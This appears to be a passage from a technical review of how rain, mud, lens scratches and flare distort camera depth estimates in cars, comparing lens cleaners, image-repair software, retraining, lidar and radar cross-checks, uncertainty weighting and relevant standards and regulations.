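*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) tested a blower on a research car in Linz, Austria. The blower sends air at up to 338 km/h through tubes to flat nozzles beside the cameras, and its parts cost less than €100. In 100-second recordings of each condition, a small 2D detector found a pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather, 8.3% in rain and 41.6% in rain with the blower running.

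The blower therefore restored a little over a third of the detection performance lost to rain, and the detector still missed the pedestrian in more than half of the frames. Some of the remaining loss may have come from rain in the air, which no lens cleaner can remove. The test was small, used one camera and did not measure distance. If drops kept landing between blasts of air, a depth estimate could jump from frame to frame even while the detector found the pedestrian.

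Sabry and colleagues consider water-repellent lenses only a partial remedy, and repellent sprays have to be reapplied often. They also mention a Texas Instruments ultrasonic cleaner that vibrates drops off the lens and costs over €100 per camera. They say the heated enclosures used in the film industry are effective for single cameras but are too expensive and use too much power for cars. They give no measured results for heating.

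The coatings on lens covers also wear out. *Fouling and Cleaning of Transparent, Functional Coatings for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* presents a test stand that dirties and cleans lens covers in repeatable cycles, including covers with artificially weathered coatings. The researchers scored the covers by image quality. If the images included objects at known distances, running a depth network on them would show how much distance error each wash removes.

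Preliminary simulations in *Vehicle Self-Soiling from Exterior Cleaning Mechanisms* suggest that, within a range of speeds, mud washed off one part of a vehicle soils others, such as the windshield. Cleaning one sensor could therefore block the view of a camera behind the windshield.

### Repairing the image

For scratches, the most direct evidence comes from the appendix of the study by He and colleagues. They reran the depth network md4all after processing the images with existing repair software. In the table, the shift is the extra distance error that scratches cause compared with clean images processed the same way.

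| Treatment | Purpose | Night-time shift, scratches optimised to make cars seem farther |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +23.0% |
| Flare7K++ | Flare removal | +21.5% |
| MFDNet | Flare removal | +19.6% |
| Zero-DCE | Brightening dark images | +22.6% |
| Retinexformer | Brightening dark images | +15.9% |
| NAFNet | Noise removal | +22.2% |
| CLAHE | Raising local contrast | +16.9% |

Flare removal left most of the error at night, but only about 30% to 45% of the shift by day. If the same range applied to md4all's largest daytime shift of −15.7%, a shift of about −5% to −7% would remain.

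Of the two flare removers, Flare7K++ left parts of the streaks in the image. MFDNet also removed real lights, including the headlights of the car ahead and a nearby lamp, which made the car less distinct and changed its estimated distance. Flare removal sometimes erased traffic lights in the Ghent and imec study too.

MFDNet and Flare7K++ also add processing time. Md4all alone needs 14.6 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics card. The total is about 50 milliseconds with MFDNet and about 170 with Flare7K++, which is twice the interval between frames from the nuScenes cameras. At 20 m/s, a car travels 3.1 m during the extra delay from Flare7K++, more than the 2 m margin in the earlier braking example.

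Retinexformer's apparent lead among the seven rows is misleading because it also changed the estimates on clean images by +7.8%. If that figure applies to the same night scenes, the total shift from an untreated clean image is 15.9 + 7.8 = 23.7%, slightly worse than no treatment. CLAHE raises the contrast of the streak along with the rest of the image. It reduced the error for scratches that make cars seem farther away, but increased the opposite error from −32.4% to −37.8%.

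All these figures are for optimised scratches. The repair software may do better or worse on ordinary ones, which He and colleagues did not test in this part of the study.

### Training with scratches

He and colleagues also retrained md4all for 10 rounds on nuScenes images, adding randomly chosen streaks to half of them. They then searched for new scratches that would mislead the retrained network.

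| Network | Clean error, day | Clean error, night | Optimised shifts, day | Optimised shifts, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original md4all | +6.6% | +13.9% | −15.7%, +11.5% | −32.4%, +23.0% |
| Retrained with streaks | +4.5% | +19.8% | −13.5%, +11.4% | −33.5%, +20.2% |

The retrained network was almost as easy to mislead as the original, so the training failed as a defence against an attacker. But the test assumes that the attacker studies the retrained network and cuts a new scratch to mislead it. Gravel and car washes leave scratches that aren't tailored to a network, so the relevant test for ordinary wear would be to try random scratches on the retrained network, and the study does not report one. Training on random streaks is close to what a developer would choose to prepare a network for ordinary wear, and training on simulated rain did help a 2D detector on real rain.

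Retraining increased md4all's average error on clean night images by 5.9 percentage points, whereas random scratches had shifted the original network's estimates by only 3.3% at night. By that comparison, retraining did more harm than the scratches. The streaks may not be the cause, because further training on nuScenes could have changed the clean error by itself. Retraining a second network for equally long without streaks would have shown whether they were responsible.

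### Comparing the camera with lidar or radar

A car with a second distance sensor, such as lidar, can check the camera's depth estimates directly. *Camera soiling detection using attention-guided camera depth and LIDAR range consistency gating* (Ravi Kumar, Yogamani and Rao, 2026), a patent held by the chip company Qualcomm, describes a way to use this check to find dirt. The software fills the gaps between lidar measurements, estimates depth from the camera image and scores how well the two agree. The score then controls how much weight each image feature gets when a network decides which areas are soiled. A patent doesn't have to prove that its method works, so this is not yet evidence that the method improves distance estimates.

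A simple calculation shows when such a comparison could work. Suppose the camera's distance errors for individual cars scatter by 15% even with a clean lens, and a change in the windshield shifts them all by 5%. One car reveals nothing. The uncertainty of an average over $n$ cars is $15\%/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift exceeds three times that uncertainty once

$$n=\left(\frac{3\times15}{5}\right)^2=81$$

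On a busy road, a car could collect 81 comparisons fairly quickly. Averaging suits a constant fault, such as a badly calibrated replacement windshield. It would work poorly for scratches, because their effects depend on the position of each headlight and can cancel out in the average.

Disagreement between the camera and lidar also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tao and colleagues show two cars side by side on a rainy day. The white car returned a normal number of lidar points and the black one almost none, so software that always trusted lidar would have discarded a correct camera detection of the black car.

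The same study tested detectors that combine both sensors on degraded or missing camera images. The researchers sprayed mud onto transparent film, held it in front of a lens and photographed it against a white background. They then cut out the mud and pasted it onto nuScenes images. In another test, they removed some of the camera images. The table gives mAP.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Mud on the lenses | Missing cameras |
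|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.9 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 56.8 | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9 | 40.7 | 37.0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0 | 45.5 | 32.7 |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 67.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 |

The camera-only detector lost 59% of its score with mud, more than the 41% that Kumar and colleagues measured with different dirt and a different detector. BEVFusion with both sensors lost 2.6 points, close to the 2.8 in their study.

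With clean cameras, MVX-Net beat CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone. With muddy cameras, it scored 11 points below CenterPoint, so the car would have been better off ignoring its cameras. MVX-Net and PointAugmenting attach image features to individual lidar points, so bad image features probably contaminate good distance measurements. TransFusion and BEVFusion combine the two kinds of data later and lost little accuracy. However, MVX-Net lost only 3.3 points to mud on the Waymo dataset, so the design doesn't fully explain the drop.

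The robust detectors do well partly because they rely mainly on lidar, as in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. When Yu and colleagues restricted the lidar's field of view, BEVFusion's mAP fell to 21.1.

### What a network's own uncertainty can add

Some depth networks estimate how uncertain each distance is. Software that combines sensors can use this to reduce the influence of a bad camera, typically by weighting each measurement by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

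$$\hat Z=\frac{Z_c/\sigma_c^2+Z_r/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_c^2+1/\sigma_r^2}$$

Here $Z_c$ and $Z_r$ are the distances measured by the camera and radar, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are their uncertainties. Suppose a car is 20 m away, the radar measures this correctly with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, and a streak makes the camera's estimate 26 m. The combined distance is 20.1 m if the depth network outputs an uncertainty of 4 m, but 23 m if it outputs 0.5 m.

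The benefit of using a network's reported uncertainty depends on whether that uncertainty rises as the image gets worse. In windshield simulations by Wolf and colleagues, the segmentation network became more overconfident as the blur increased. None of the studies described here tested whether a depth network's uncertainty rises with its error under dirt, scratches or flare.

A soiling detector could raise the uncertainty assigned to depth estimates even when the depth network doesn't recognise its own mistake. Das and colleagues want a car to reduce its confidence in soiled areas and keep using the clean ones. The detector would still have to notice the fault, which remains a problem with scratches, and judge its severity, which TiledSoilingNet did poorly.

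A higher uncertainty estimate doesn't correct the estimated distance, but a car with only cameras can respond to it by slowing down, leaving more room or handing control to the driver. If a 3D detector misses another car, it outputs no uncertainty for that car, so a separate warning that part of the view is unreliable would be more useful.

### Standards and regulations

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a component failing, for example when a sensor performs poorly in certain conditions. It sets out a process in which developers look for conditions that could cause dangerous behaviour, test the system under them and justify the remaining risk. Developers define the criteria for acceptable risk, so the standard sets no common limit on depth error.

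The standard IEEE 2020-2024 (IEEE, 2025) provides objective methods for measuring the image quality of car cameras, including flare, contrast, geometry and resolution. Its keywords also include spatial frequency response, which is closely related to the MTF. Common methods should make it easier for a carmaker to specify how much flare it will accept from a supplier. They can't replace testing the accuracy of distance estimates, because the RoboDepth results showed that the same blur harms some depth networks far more than others.

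UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) comes closer to a binding rule on degraded cameras. It covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. An active system must be able to detect and respond to failures that affect its safe operation, such as sensor blockage or misalignment. It must then end the affected assistance safely, gradually if possible, and show the driver at least a visual signal.

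The wording is weaker for conditions outside the system's declared limits, which the system only has to "aim to" detect. When it detects that the car is approaching such a limit, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time". A warning immediately before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes, would hardly meet that requirement. If the system can't detect one of its declared limits, the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that this doesn't affect safety. A scratch that matters only under headlights is hard to classify under these rules, because it is permanent damage with an intermittent effect.

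The regulation also defines detection range as the distance at which the system reliably recognises an object, allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. That should oblige manufacturers to consider ageing lens covers. These provisions set no maximum depth error, so a system could recognise a car at the required range and still place it 30% too far away. They also don't specify how much of a lens may be blocked before the system must react. The UN working party has since adopted a draft of further amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the requirements may change.
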